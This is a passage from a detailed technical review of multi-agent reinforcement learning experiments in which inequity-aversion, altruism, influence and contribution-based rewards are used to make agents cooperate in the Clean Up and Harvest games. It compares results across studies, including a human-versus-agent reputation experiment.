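If a designer used the lead in this way, with $\Phi$ equal to minus the agent's average lead, an agent would lose reward as it pulled ahead and get it back as the others caught up. These changes would cancel out over the episode, leaving free riding as rewarding as before. The penalty of Hughes and colleagues is not returned when the others catch up. Its discounted total is β times the sum of all the leads along the way, which depends on how the agent plays. Mohamed and colleagues observe that social preferences in general are meant to change which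 policies are best. Clean Up calls for such a change, because the selfish agents that Eccles and colleagues had induced to clean went back to free riding once the pressure to clean was removed, and faster learning would not have prevented this.

### Agents that give apples away

Clean Up is a complicated game, so before relying on the penalty there, it helps to know whether it makes learning agents share when sharing is a simple choice. Hughes and colleagues built three small two-player games modelled on the dictator game, in which one person decides how much of a sum of money to give to a stranger. The two agents are in separate rooms and can affect each other only by pressing a button. An episode ends when all the apples are gone.

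In *Dictate apples*, every apple starts in the left room, and the left agent has a button that sends the uneaten apples to the right room. In *Give apples*, the left agent starts with twice as many apples as the right agent, and its button adds apples to the right room without reducing the left agent's own supply. *Take apples* starts with the same two-to-one split, but the agent with fewer apples has the button, which removes all the apples remaining in the other agent's room. The agent that presses the button gains no apples in any of the three games.

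As expected, selfish agents did not press the button. Agents averse to being ahead pressed it significantly more often in *Give apples* and *Dictate apples*. The result in *Dictate apples* is stronger evidence of generosity, since pressing there can only reduce the number of apples the agent eats. Agents averse to being behind pressed the button in *Take apples*, where it destroyed a partner's apples and benefited them only by narrowing the gap. As the theory predicts, the weight β produced generosity and the weight α produced spoiling.

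Hughes and colleagues compare this with human dictator games, in which most people give away between 10% and 50% of the money. The resemblance is loose, because their result is how often agents pressed a button, while the human figure is a share of the money. Fehr and Schmidt's utility doesn't account for the human range very well either, since it implies that a dictator with β below 0.5 should keep everything and one with β above 0.5 should give exactly half. The learning agents face a less rigid choice. The button in *Dictate apples* moves only the apples that are left, so an agent can set the split by choosing how long to eat before pressing. *Give apples* and *Dictate apples* also can't distinguish a dislike of being ahead from plain altruism, since an altruist would press in both.

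## What the Clean Up experiments found

In the button games, an agent averse to being ahead could help its partner with a single press, but Clean Up has no such button. An agent there can reduce its lead by eating less or by walking to the river and cleaning it so that the others have more to eat, though it may never discover that cleaning helps. Hughes and colleagues found that groups of five such agents learned to clean and gathered far more apples than selfish groups. Other teams have tested the same idea, and one found an even larger gain, one a slight gain and one a small loss.

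### Scoring a group

The usual measure is the collective return, the total reward that all the agents earn in an episode. Trained agents seldom fine one another, so the collective return is close to the number of apples eaten. In their appendix, Hughes and colleagues describe it first as a sum over all agents and then as an average over them, but their formula divides the sum by the number of steps. A group of five that eats 275 apples in 1,000 steps could therefore score 275, 55 or 0.275. All returns below are group totals over a 1,000-step episode.

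A total does not show who cleaned or who ate. Hughes and colleagues therefore also count the waste cells that the agents remove, and they measure equality as

$$E = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}|R_i - R_j|}{2N\sum_{i} R_i}$$

where $R_i$ is agent $i$'s return. The fraction is the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. Equality is 1 when everyone earns the same and $1/N$ when one agent earns everything, so for five agents it runs from 0.2 to 1. It means nothing early in training, when fines can outweigh the apples and push the group's total below zero.

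Mohamed and colleagues use two measures that are more sensitive to the worst-off agent. They average each agent's return over the last 20,000 steps of training, so that an agent that cleans in one episode and eats in the next doesn't count as poor. The smallest of these averages is the lowest agent return. Nash welfare combines all of them in a geometric mean:

$$W = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(1+\max(\bar R_i,\,0)\bigr)\right)^{1/N} - 1$$

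For a given total, $W$ is highest when the agents all earn the same amount, and it drops steeply if any agent earns nothing. The table applies the measures to three imaginary groups that each eat 1,200 apples.

| Apples eaten by each agent | Equality | Lowest agent return | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240, 240, 240, 240, 240 | 1.00 | 240 | 240 |
| 300, 300, 300, 150, 150 | 0.85 | 150 | 227 |
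| 400, 400, 400, 0, 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 35 |

The last group resembles one where two agents do all the cleaning and never eat. Its Nash welfare is less than a sixth of the second group's, even though its equality of 0.60 seems tolerable.

### The original result

Hughes and colleagues trained their agents with asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C), an algorithm in which many copies of each agent play separate games and their experience updates a single policy. They tried a range of penalty weights and got their best results for aversion to being ahead with β = 0.05. The selfish groups used the same algorithm without the penalty.

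In the groups averse to being ahead, two of the five agents consistently cleaned large amounts of waste, and the groups achieved a high collective return without relying on fines. Hughes and colleagues plot return, waste cleaned and equality over training but do not print the final values. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018), which shares two authors, Hughes and Leibo, with the original study, lists a return of 275 for the inequity-averse groups. It lists 89 for selfish A3C agents that Jaques and colleagues trained themselves. The inequity-averse groups' return was therefore about three times as high, though the two numbers come from separate experiments and Jaques and colleagues tuned their selfish agents independently.

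Even with the penalty, three of the five agents left most of the cleaning to the other two, although all five had the same β. This is possible because the penalty depends on differences in reward, not effort. If a cleaner returns to the orchard often enough to eat as many apples as the others, they incur no penalty for leaving the cleaning to it.

Hughes and colleagues also tested aversion to being behind, and it did not increase cooperation in Clean Up. This aversion, a positive α, gives an agent a reason to fine those who are ahead of it. Hughes and colleagues argue that a fine may push a free rider to try something new but does not make cleaning in particular more attractive. In Harvest, their other game, apples grow back only near other apples, so a group does well if its members limit how much they eat. Aversion to being behind worked much better than aversion to being ahead in that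 game, because an agent fined for eating too much only has to stop doing so.

The size of the α penalty supports the same conclusion. In a group of five with α = 5, the best value in their search, an agent whose reward trace is 0 loses 5/4 = 1.25 on every step when one other agent's trace is 1, which is more than the reward for eating an apple. An agent that cleans is often in this position, and cleaning increases its penalty at first because the new apples go to agents that are already ahead of it.

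### Repeating the comparison with selfish agents

Mohamed and colleagues posted the clearest independent confirmation in October 2026. They trained groups of five agents for 5 million steps per run with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an actor-critic algorithm that limits how much one update can change the policy. To avoid reporting a lucky run, they chose the settings for each kind of agent on three random seeds and then trained new agents on eight others. Selfish groups earned 248 ± 198, and groups with inequity aversion earned 964 ± 107 (95% intervals). The lowest agent return was also higher with inequity aversion (96 versus 5), as was Nash welfare (178 versus 37).

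Mohamed and colleagues don't report the weights that their search selected for five agents. For groups of three and seven, it selected α = 0 and β = 0.03, close to the 0.05 used in the 2018 experiment. The search selected a weak penalty because agents under a strong one stopped eating altogether. The division of labour was also similar to that in 2018, with the two lowest earners doing at least 71% of the cleaning. The poorest agent earned about half the group's average.

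Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi (2023) did not reproduce the gain in *Environmental-Impact Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They also trained five agents with PPO, set β to 0.05 and α to 0, and ran each method 15 times, leaving out its best and worst runs. The inequity-averse groups earned 432 on average, and the selfish groups earned 484. They report no intervals for these averages, so the penalty may have slightly reduced earnings or had no effect.

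In a paper posted in July 2026 but in the format of the 2022 AAMAS conference, Wei and colleagues tested pairs of agents instead of groups of five. They trained each pair for 50,000 episodes with advantage actor-critic (A2C), a close relative of A3C, and repeated this ten times for each method. In a hard setting where the cleaning beam failed half the time, inequity-averse pairs earned about 140 and selfish pairs about 120.

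| Study | Agents | Algorithm | Weights | Selfish return | Inequity-averse return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues | 5 | A3C | β = 0.05 | 89 (trained by Jaques and colleagues) | 275 |
| Mohamed and colleagues | 5 | PPO | not printed | 248 | 964 |
| Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi | 5 | PPO | β = 0.05, α = 0 | 484 | 432 |
| Wei and colleagues | 2 | A2C | both aversions active, weights not printed | 120 | 140 |

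Comparisons down a column mean little. Even the selfish groups of five differ more than fivefold, from 89 to 484, so the version of the game and the details of training matter at least as much as the penalty. The agents of Mohamed and colleagues could also see the whole map. When the researchers restricted the view to the usual 15-by-15 window, retuned the agents and trained them for 7 million steps, inequity-averse groups earned 573 instead of 964. More training doesn't account for the high scores either, since Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi trained their agents for more than 200 million steps. The fair comparison is along each row, between agents that played the same game under the same algorithm. (The first row falls short of this standard, since its two numbers come from different papers.)

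Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi could have found no gain for several reasons. They did not tune their agents, and they used a β that Hughes and colleagues had chosen for a different algorithm. Their selfish groups were also already earning 484, so some agents must have been cleaning. The penalty has less room to help such a group than one whose orchard is empty.

It is also unclear whether they tested the same penalty. Their formula for inequity-averse agents compares rewards from a single step, and they introduce the reward trace only when describing a method of their own. Wei and colleagues also describe comparing rewards at the previous time step. Without the trace, a β of 0.05 would have penalized an agent by at most 0.05 per apple, regardless of who was ahead, and there would be little reason to expect more cleaning. Of the later tests, only the one by Mohamed and colleagues clearly used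 the trace, and they found a large gain.

Another explanation for the result for pairs is that selfish agents can learn to clean without the penalty. With only one rival, a cleaner has a better chance of eating some of the apples it has made possible. Wei and colleagues counted an agent as a cleaner if it fired its cleaning beam at least 50 times per episode on average. By this standard, all ten selfish pairs consisted of one cleaner and one free rider on both the hard and normal settings. The penalty therefore had to get the second agent to clean too, and it seldom did. Both agents cleaned in two of the ten inequity-averse pairs on the hard setting and in three on the normal one. In one inequity-averse pair on the hard setting, neither agent cleaned.

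### Agents rewarded for influence

Aversion to being ahead was one of the first motives that got learning agents to cooperate in Clean Up, as Hughes and colleagues recalled in their 2025 study, and researchers have since tried many others. Jaques and colleagues rewarded agents for influencing what the others did. At each step, agent $k$ receives

$$c^k = \sum_{j \neq k} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left[\,p(a^j \mid a^k, s^j)\;\big\|\;p(a^j \mid s^j)\,\right]$$

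in addition to its reward from the game. The first distribution inside the brackets gives the probabilities of agent $j$'s possible actions, given what $k$ actually did and what $j$ can see. The second gives the same probabilities averaged over everything that $k$ might have done instead. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart the two are, so $k$ earns more when its choice makes a larger difference to $j$'s behaviour. Calculating this requires no knowledge of anyone else's reward.

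Rewarding influence does not obviously lead to a clean river, and Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could influence others in uncooperative ways. In one group they examined, the agent with the influence reward had learned to move only when it was going after an apple. An agent that could not see the orchard could then tell from these movements whether there were apples.

Jaques and colleagues tried three versions of the influence reward with five agents each. The group earned 190 when only some agents received the reward and 166 when agents influenced one another through messages. It earned 392 when each agent learned to predict the others' actions and calculated its influence from those predictions, and this was the only version to beat the 275 of the inequity-averse groups. They copied the 275 from the earlier work and did not rerun those agents, so a difference in tuning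 could have widened or narrowed the gap.

Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi trained influence agents and inequity-averse agents under the same conditions, and the influence agents did better, 554 to 432. But the inequity-averse agents did no better than selfish ones, possibly because of the implementation, so this is weak evidence about the penalty when it works.

Their own method earned 663. It keeps the form of the inequity penalty but multiplies every other agent's trace by an estimate of how much that agent has changed the environment. An agent can then count as ahead of a partner that has eaten just as much if the partner has contributed little. In the recordings they watched, one agent still did the cleaning, following a regular circuit through the river and the orchard, while the other four gathered apples.

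### Agents that value others' rewards

An altruistic agent adds some of the others' rewards to its own, whether or not it is ahead. This is the most obvious alternative to inequity aversion for a designer who already lets agents see one another's rewards. In the Clean Up experiments of Mohamed and colleagues, altruistic groups earned 1,530 ± 289, about 60% more than groups with inequity aversion, but the poorest agent in an altruistic group earned nothing.

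| Motive | Collective return | Lowest agent return | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 248 ± 198 | 5 ± 5 | 37 ± 30 |
| Inequity aversion | 964 ± 107 | 96 ± 18 | 178 ± 21 |
| Altruism | 1,530 ± 289 | 0 | 70 ± 34 |
| Weighted sum of own and others' rewards | 1,405 ± 316 | 5 ± 13 | 65 ± 38 |

The two poorest agents in the altruistic groups did 96% of the cleaning, while the richest ate a third of the apples and cleaned almost nothing. Choosing the settings by Nash welfare instead of total return raised the poorest agent's return only to 3, and the groups earned 1,159.

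Jaques and colleagues had found the same pattern with a different algorithm. They gave each agent its own reward plus a fraction η of everyone else's, and the best value of η was 0.85. In their whole search they found no solution with a collective return above 20 in which every agent earned something.

The reward function may explain this. Suppose an altruistic cleaner with η = 0.85 could walk to the orchard and eat an apple that another agent would otherwise eat. It would get 1 for eating the apple and 0.85 for leaving it, so the trip would gain it only 0.15, and the river would fill up with waste in the meantime. The cleaner does better by staying at the river, and the group eats more when nobody spends time walking back and forth. An inequity-averse group can't divide the work this way without a penalty, because every agent in the orchard keeps losing reward as long as the cleaners have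 nothing.

Altruism is the better choice if the designer cares only about the number of apples. The altruistic groups ate an average of about 306 apples per agent, compared with 193 in the inequity-averse groups. But the inequity-averse groups had much higher Nash welfare, 178 against 70, entirely because they divided the apples more evenly.

Wei and colleagues tried to get both advantages from one reward. For two agents with returns $R_1$ and $R_2$, the first agent's utility is

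$$u_1 = \left(s\,R_1^{\rho} + (1-s)\,R_2^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

where $s$ is the weight on its own return. With ρ = 1 this is a weighted average, as for an ordinary altruist. Lower values of ρ make an unequal division less attractive. Wei and colleagues used $s = 0.3$ and ρ = 0.2 in Clean Up. With these values an even split of 100 apples is worth 50 to the agent, but giving all 100 to its partner is worth about 17 and keeping them all is worth only 0.2. The formula also uses the rewards still to come in the episode, whereas the reward trace looks only at the past.

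The table compares this reward with three others on the hard setting, and its last column also covers the normal setting. The richer agent's share is a rough estimate based on the average equality score.

| What each agent is rewarded for | Return | Richer agent's share | Cleaning actions per episode | Pairs in which both clean (hard, normal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own reward | 120 | 83% | 180 | 0, 0 of 10 |
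| The average of both rewards | 180 | 97% | 280 | 0, 0 of 10 |
| Its own reward, with inequity aversion | 140 | 70% | 170 | 2, 3 of 10 |
| Altruism and fairness combined | 310 | 62% | 300 | 9, 6 of 10 |

The pairs rewarded for the average of both returns behaved like the altruistic groups of five. They cleaned far more than selfish pairs and earned 50% more, but one agent received nearly all of the return. Inequity aversion gave the poorer agent a larger share but did not increase cleaning. The combined reward did best on every measure, and its lead over inequity aversion in total return is too large to dismiss.

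The comparison was uneven, though, because Wei and colleagues searched for good values of $s$ and ρ but report neither the weights of their inequity-averse agents nor a search for them. Those agents also had both aversions, and the aversion to being behind (α) had not helped in the original experiment. A pair with a well-chosen β and no α might have come closer to the combined reward's results. The combined reward has not been compared with the inequity penalty in groups of five in Clean Up, where selfish agents often fail to produce even one steady cleaner.

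## What the penalty makes profitable: cleaning, sharing or not eating

The pairs that Wei and colleagues trained became more equal without cleaning more, so the penalty does not always lead agents to clean. Hughes and colleagues (2018) argue that the penalty first lowers the payoff of free riding, and agents then learn that cleaning is the fastest way to reduce it. But agents can also reduce the penalty by leaving apples for the others or by not eating.

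### How far the payoff of free riding must fall

Hughes and colleagues work out the first step in an appendix. They imagine a large group of $N$ players, $x$ of whom cooperate, and look only at the next few steps of the game. In that time a cooperator earns $c$ and a defector earns a larger amount, $d$, so the average payoff is

$$\bar R = d - (d-c)\frac{x}{N}$$

A cooperator is never ahead of the average, so the penalty leaves its payoff at $c$. A defector is ahead by $(d-c)x/N$. With weight β on that lead (the appendix uses the letter α), its payoff falls from $d$ to

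$$\tilde D = d - \beta\,(d-c)\frac{x}{N}$$

Cooperating pays more when this is less than $c$, which happens when

$$\frac{x}{N} > \frac{1}{\beta}$$

Hughes and colleagues draw a diagram in which cooperating gives a higher payoff than defecting once enough players cooperate, but they don't say how large β must be for this. Since $x/N$ cannot exceed 1, β must be greater than 1. Suppose that in a short period a defector gathers 10 apples and a cooperator gathers 2. The table gives the defector's payoff after the penalty, in bold where it is lower than the cooperator's.

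| β | A quarter cooperate | Half cooperate | Three quarters cooperate | Nearly all cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| 1.5 | 7 | 4 | **1** | **−2** |
| 3 | 4 | **−2** | **−8** | **−14** |

A β above 1 is higher than Fehr and Schmidt thought plausible in people. Requiring it is also stricter than their condition for the token game, $a + \beta \ge 1$, where $a$ is what a contributor gets back from each token. The appendix covers only the next few steps, before a cleaner has gained anything from cleaning, which in effect sets $a$ to zero.

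Even a β above 1 doesn't remove the bad outcome. With β = 1.5, defecting is still more rewarding until two thirds of the group cooperate, so the penalty can only sustain cooperation that has already begun. Hughes and colleagues say that the earliest behaviour agents learn in Clean Up produces several cooperators, but they don't report measuring this, and selfish agents learn to collect apples faster than they learn to clean. The claim is still not unreasonable, because agents that act at random sometimes fire their cleaning beams, and agents can't free ride when there are no apples to collect.

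A weaker penalty might also help without making free riding the worse choice. Hughes and colleagues point out that agents have to learn free riding by trial and error and do it badly at first. An agent that already cleans may therefore keep cleaning if the extra payoff from free riding is too small to make up for its early mistakes. This could keep agents cleaning, but it can't explain how they learned to clean in the first place.

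### What one apple costs

The best value of β in the experiments was 0.05, a twentieth of what the appendix requires. But the appendix applies the penalty once, whereas a learning agent incurs it at every step while it is ahead. Hughes and colleagues do not calculate the total penalty, but their formula allows a rough estimate.

Suppose that an agent is already level with the others or ahead of them when it eats an apple, and that a share $f$ of the others stay behind it until the effect of that apple has faded. The apple's contribution to the reward trace shrinks by the factor γλ at every step, so the penalties from it add up to

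$$\beta f\left(1 + \gamma\lambda + (\gamma\lambda)^2 + \cdots\right) = \frac{\beta f}{1-\gamma\lambda}$$

For example, if γλ = 0.96 and β = 0.05, the effective weight β/(1 − γλ) is 1.25, just above the appendix's threshold. Eating an apple then brings a total penalty of 1.25 if everyone else stays behind, and about 0.63 if half of them do. Since the apple is worth 1, a lone eater loses 0.25 by eating it, while an agent that is ahead of only half the others still gains about 0.37.

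The answer depends on how fast the trace fades. With the factor of 0.975 that Wang and colleagues used, eating the apple would subtract 2 from a lone eater's reward. With the 0.891 that Demir and colleagues used in other games, it would subtract only 0.46, and eating would always bring a net gain. Whether 0.05 is a strong or a weak penalty therefore depends on this factor, which Hughes and colleagues did not publish.

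The estimate also leaves out discounting. An agent with γ = 0.99 gives later penalties less weight, which lowers the total penalty for a lone eater from 1.25 to about 1.01. The penalty is smaller still if the others soon catch up or if the agent was behind when it ate. So the calculation shows that a β of 0.05 could cancel most or all of the value of an apple, but not that it did so in the experiment.

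In a group of five with these numbers, eating is a net loss only for an agent that is ahead of all four others. When three agents eat equally and two clean without eating, each eater is ahead of two others and gains about 0.37 per apple, so the penalty would no longer give any of them a reason to leave the orchard. This fits the division of labour in the original experiment, where two agents did most of the cleaning, although a different decay factor would change when eating becomes a net loss.

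### Three ways to lose a lead

When eating becomes a net loss, an agent has a reason to stop eating, but not yet a reason to clean. Over the next few timesteps, cleaning the river and standing still both earn nothing. The appendix's algebra doesn't distinguish between them, so the argument needs its second step to explain why an agent would clean.

Hughes and colleagues write that trial and error "will quickly discover" cleaning as the fastest way to reduce the penalty, because cleaning creates more apples for others to eat. They offer this explanation in their discussion but do not test it. Hughes and colleagues (2025) repeat it in similar words, saying that the penalty for past eating continues until the others have eaten too, so an agent has reason to clean.

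A lead also shrinks on its own. With γλ = 0.96, it halves after 17 steps in which nobody eats. A cleaner loses its lead at least as fast as an agent that stands still. Any further benefit from cleaning comes only after the agent has walked to the river and removed some waste, a new apple has grown, and another agent has eaten it. An agent in the orchard can get a similar benefit much sooner by letting someone who is behind take the next apple.

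When an agent that is behind eats an apple, the leader's average lead over the four others falls by a quarter of an apple. With the same illustrative numbers, this reduces the leader's total penalty over time by 1.25/4, or about 0.31, if the other agent stays behind.

| What the agent does | Gain if ahead of all four others | Gain if ahead of two others |
|---|---|---|
| Eats an apple | −0.25 | 0.37 |
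| Leaves it, and nobody else eats it | 0 | 0 |
| Leaves it, and an agent that is behind eats it | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Cleans instead, and agents that are behind eat two extra apples | 0.63 | 0.63 |

Cleaning is the best option if, for each apple the cleaner gives up, agents that are behind get at least two extra apples. But the agent has to learn that cleaning has this effect, whereas it can leave an apple uneaten without knowing anything about the river.

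#### Sharing without more cleaning

Wei and colleagues conclude that, in pairs of agents, the penalty reduced inequality mainly by getting the free rider to leave some of the apples to its partner, rather than by getting the pair to clean more. They also measured how evenly the two agents divided the cleaning, on a scale from 0, when one agent does all of it, to 1. Selfish pairs scored 0 and inequity-averse pairs scored 0.22.

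The free rider may have sacrificed less than "sharing" suggests. The average returns and equality scores imply that the richer agent ate roughly 100 apples per episode in both kinds of pair, while the poorer agent ate about 20 in one and about 42 in the other. These figures are rough because they combine averages over ten pairs, but they suggest that the free rider let its partner have the additional apples and gave up few of its own. The agents were also averse to being behind and may have compared only the rewards of a single step, so the result doesn't settle what a well-chosen β would do.

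Wei and colleagues also varied the altruism and fairness parts of their combined reward separately. They first held the weight on an agent's own return at 0.3 and lowered ρ from 1 to −0.2, which strengthens the dislike of an uneven division. Each pair of agents then divided both the apples and the cleaning more evenly, but the total amount of cleaning did not change significantly. Next, they held ρ at 0.6 and reduced the weight on an agent's own return from 0.9 to 0.1, which gives more weight to the partner's reward. Total cleaning increased, although equality collapsed at the lowest weights.

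The penalty on being ahead gives an agent some of each motive. The agent acts like an altruist while it is ahead, but once it loses its lead it has no reason to clean for the others' sake. If it can lose its lead by leaving a few apples uneaten, it may never clean for anyone.

#### Nobody eats

Agents can also avoid the penalty in a less welcome way, by not eating. Each time Mohamed and colleagues trained groups of five with a strong β, the agents stopped eating, and they harvested nothing on any of the three random seeds used for tuning. Because all five agents were equal, they incurred no penalty.

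The estimated penalty for eating an apple helps to explain why such a group might stay as it is. If nobody has eaten, the first agent to eat is ahead of everyone, so $f = 1$, and that agent does better to leave the apple alone whenever the effective weight is greater than 1. The appendix's argument requires the same threshold, so a penalty strong enough to make a lone free rider prefer cleaning in the short run is also strong enough to make a lone eater prefer not to eat. If no agent wants to eat apples, none has a reason to clean so that more will grow.

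The group would do better if everyone ate at about the same rate, because any leads would then be small and brief. But early in training, agents come across apples rarely and at different times, so whoever eats first is likely to be far ahead. Mohamed and colleagues give a related explanation, that the traces make a cleaner look further behind than its prospects justify, but they say they have not tested it directly.

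With the β of 0.03 that the search selected for groups of three and seven, and the illustrative factor of 0.96, eating an apple would add at most 0.75 to the eater's total penalty, so eating would always be profitable. The weights that worked best may have been too weak to satisfy the appendix's condition. In that case, the penalty must promote cleaning in some way other than making free riding unprofitable.

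#### Sharing as a step towards cleaning

In the inequity-averse groups of Mohamed and colleagues, the two poorest agents did most of the cleaning and the richest did almost none. If agents cleaned to reduce their leads, we would expect the richest to do most of it, at least until they were no longer ahead. A poor agent may be ahead for a while after a visit to the orchard, but on average it is behind, and an agent that is behind everyone incurs no penalty from β.

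A more likely reason for such an agent to clean is that it gets to eat some of the resulting apples. In selfish groups, cleaning dies out largely because others eat those apples before the cleaner arrives. If the penalty makes the agents in the orchard a little slower to take every apple, more are left for the cleaner, and cleaning starts to earn reward. The poorest agent did eat far more in the inequity-averse groups than in the selfish ones. The poorer agents in Wei and colleagues' pairs also gained, but their gain did not lead to more cleaning.

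On this account, leaving apples for others can be an alternative to cleaning, but it can also make cleaning worthwhile. The evidence is consistent with this account but does not prove it, since a clean river would give everyone more to eat whatever caused the cleaning. A direct test would record whether agents go to the river when their traces are higher than others', as Hughes and colleagues' explanation implies, or mostly when they are lower.

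### Why the same penalty did little in Harvest

If the penalty encourages agents to leave apples alone, it ought to work well in Harvest, where that is all cooperation requires. In Hughes and colleagues' (2018) version, the chance that an apple grows back on an empty cell depends on how many apples remain within two steps of it. The chance is 5% per timestep with three or more apples, 2% with two and 0.5% with one. With none, it is zero, so a patch that agents strip bare stays empty for the rest of the episode.

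Yet in Harvest, agents averse to being ahead did only slightly better than selfish agents, both in the number of apples eaten and in how long the supply lasted. Hughes and colleagues explain that the penalty is a noisy signal of when to hold back. Who is ahead at any moment depends on exactly where the remaining apples are, and this changes quickly, so an agent can learn little from the penalty about whether it has just harmed the orchard.

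They also appeal to the payoff algebra. The penalty needs a group that already has many cooperators, and the first thing agents learn in Harvest is to eat whatever they can reach. Aversion to being behind, which acts through fines, works from the opposite end. Let $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_d$ stand for how heavily the resulting losses fall on cooperators and defectors. The payoffs become

$$\tilde C = c - \alpha_c (d-c)\left(1-\frac{x}{N}\right), \qquad \tilde D = d - \alpha_d (d-c)\left(1-\frac{x}{N}\right)$$

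and cooperating pays more when

$$(\alpha_d - \alpha_c)\left(1-\frac{x}{N}\right) > 1$$

This condition is easiest to satisfy when few players cooperate. With $\alpha_d - \alpha_c = 2$, for example, cooperating has a higher payoff than defecting until half the group cooperates. The argument assumes that agents fine defectors more than they fine one another, and that someone starts fining.

Hughes and colleagues report that their Harvest groups lost huge amounts of reward to fines even as they preserved the apples. In the seven-player version that Mohamed and colleagues used, inequity-averse groups ended with an average return of −1,935, compared with 211 for selfish groups. The result varied enormously from run to run, but only fines can push a group's return below zero.

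Wei and colleagues' results point to a simpler reason why β has so little effect in Harvest, which is that agents can overeat there without becoming unequal. Their selfish pairs divided the apples almost equally, with an equality score of 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1, and still left hardly any apples on the map by the end of an episode. The inequity-averse pairs scored 0.93 and ate fewer apples, about 430 against 490, though Wei and colleagues trained each method with only one random seed. Agents that strip an orchard at the same pace have equal traces, so they incur no penalty for being ahead. In Clean Up, free riding does create a gap, because the agent that cleans is away from the apples while the others eat.

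### Comparing contributions instead of earnings

Agents can avoid the penalty without cleaning, by sharing or not eating, because it depends on earnings. A designer could prevent this by comparing how much each agent cleans instead. Eccles and colleagues made this comparison for some of the imitating partners that got a selfish agent to clean, scoring an action 1 if it removed waste and 0 otherwise. The selfish agent learned to lead periodic trips to the river, and several imitators would follow it. This kept apples available throughout the episode.

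McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, instead gave every agent a penalty in the style of Fehr and Schmidt, but applied it to cleaning. Each agent $j$ has a contribution trace

$$c_j^t = 0.97\,c_j^{t-1} + q_j^t$$

where $q_j^t$ is 1 if the agent cleaned on that step and 0 otherwise. The agent then receives, in addition to its reward from the game,

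$$-\,\kappa_{\text{less}}\max(\bar c - c_{\text{self}},\,0)\;-\;\kappa_{\text{more}}\max(c_{\text{self}}-\bar c,\,0)$$

Here $c_{\text{self}}$ is the agent's own trace and $\bar c$ is the group's average. The paper calls the two weights α and β, but they don't apply to earnings. The weights vary slightly between agents, the first from 2.4 to 3.0 and the second from 0.16 to 0.20. An agent whose trace is 1 below the average loses about 2.7 on that step, more than the value of two apples, while one whose trace is 1 above it loses only about 0.18.

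A free rider can escape this penalty only by cleaning or by waiting until the others stop. Leaving apples for others or refusing to eat doesn't help, since neither counts as cleaning. The penalty still has a weakness, because a group in which nobody cleans has no differences in contribution and incurs no penalty. But when some agents clean by chance, the formula gives those who clean less an incentive to clean more that is about fifteen times as strong as the incentive it gives the others to clean less.

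McKee and colleagues present the penalty as a desire for a good reputation. Hughes and colleagues (2025) later link it to competitive altruism, the idea that people compete to appear more generous than their peers. The formula doesn't quite match competitive altruism, because an agent does best when it cleans exactly as much as the average and gains nothing by cleaning more. The motive is closer to a dislike of doing less than one's share.

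#### Testing the model against people

McKee and colleagues compared the model with human players under two conditions. In the identifiable condition, every player had a different colour, and bars on the screen showed how much each of the five players had recently cleaned. In the anonymous condition, the other players all looked alike, and people saw only their own bar. For the learning agents, the anonymous condition added heavy noise to the information about who had cleaned.

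The researchers trained 120 agents for each condition, then sorted them into 24 groups of five that played seven episodes without further learning. They also recruited 120 people and put them in groups of five. Each human group played seven episodes under each condition, and half the groups began with the anonymous one. The human episodes lasted 2,000 steps, or about two minutes, and people earned money for their points.

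The table gives the group averages that Hughes and colleagues (2025) report. Returns are group totals per episode. The turn-taking score is 0 if one player makes every trip to the river and 1 if all five go in strict rotation.

| Measure | People, identifiable | People, anonymous | Agents, identifiable | Agents, anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return | 1,227 | 982 | 604 | 339 |
| Steps spent cleaning | 396 | 337 | 422 | 299 |
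| Turn-taking score | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.56 |

Both people and agents cleaned more, earned more and took turns more when others could see what they did. These comparisons between conditions are fair, but people's returns can't be compared with agents' returns, because people played longer episodes in which apples grew under different settings. On a seven-point scale, people's concern about what others thought of their cleaning averaged 4.0 in the identifiable condition and 1.8 in the anonymous one, which supports the idea that reputation influenced them.

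Anonymous human groups still did 85% as much cleaning as identifiable ones and earned 80% as much, so Hughes and colleagues go too far in saying that anonymity "destroys" human cooperation in this game. Identifiability had a larger effect in the model than in people, raising the agents' return by 78% compared with 25% for humans.

People in the anonymous condition could not tell the others apart, and they also lost the bars that showed how much the others had cleaned, so either loss could account for the drop. In the model, the effect on cleaning is partly built in, because noise in the contribution record weakens the signal that pushes agents to clean. Turn-taking is more impressive because no part of the reward specifically encourages it. Agents could have divided the river into territories instead, but identifiability led to more overlap in where players cleaned, in both human and agent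 groups. Hughes and colleagues suggest that rotation is easier to learn. A cleaner's return to the orchard is soon followed by fewer apples, so it is a fairly reliable cue to go and clean.

Hughes and colleagues point out that an earnings-based penalty would not predict these results, because it depends on how rewards are distributed and not on who receives them. This does not show that people in Clean Up are indifferent to being ahead. In both conditions, the display showed players their own score but not anyone else's, so the experiment did not vary what they knew about one another's earnings.

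#### What cleaning costs people

The human data do, however, give some indication of how strong an aversion to being ahead would have to be. Within a group, each extra cleaning step above the group's average was associated with 0.97 fewer apples relative to the other members. Across groups, each extra step in the average was associated with 3.69 more apples per person. Taken at face value, these figures imply that if one of five players cleans for one more step, that player loses only about 0.04 apples and each of the others gains about 0.93. A very small β would offset this loss.

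This calculation probably understates how much a player gives up by cleaning. Groups that cleaned more may also have been better at the game, and the two figures average over easy and hard cases. The temptation to free ride was much greater when everyone else was cooperating. Players who free rode while the other four cooperated ate 465 apples on average, compared with 372 for players in groups where all five cooperated. Even so, from these data, the appendix's requirement of a β above 1 appears to be a worst case. It applies to the first few steps, when a cleaner has given up reward and gained nothing in return. Over a whole episode, the cleaner may recover much of that loss.

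#### What the designer has to know

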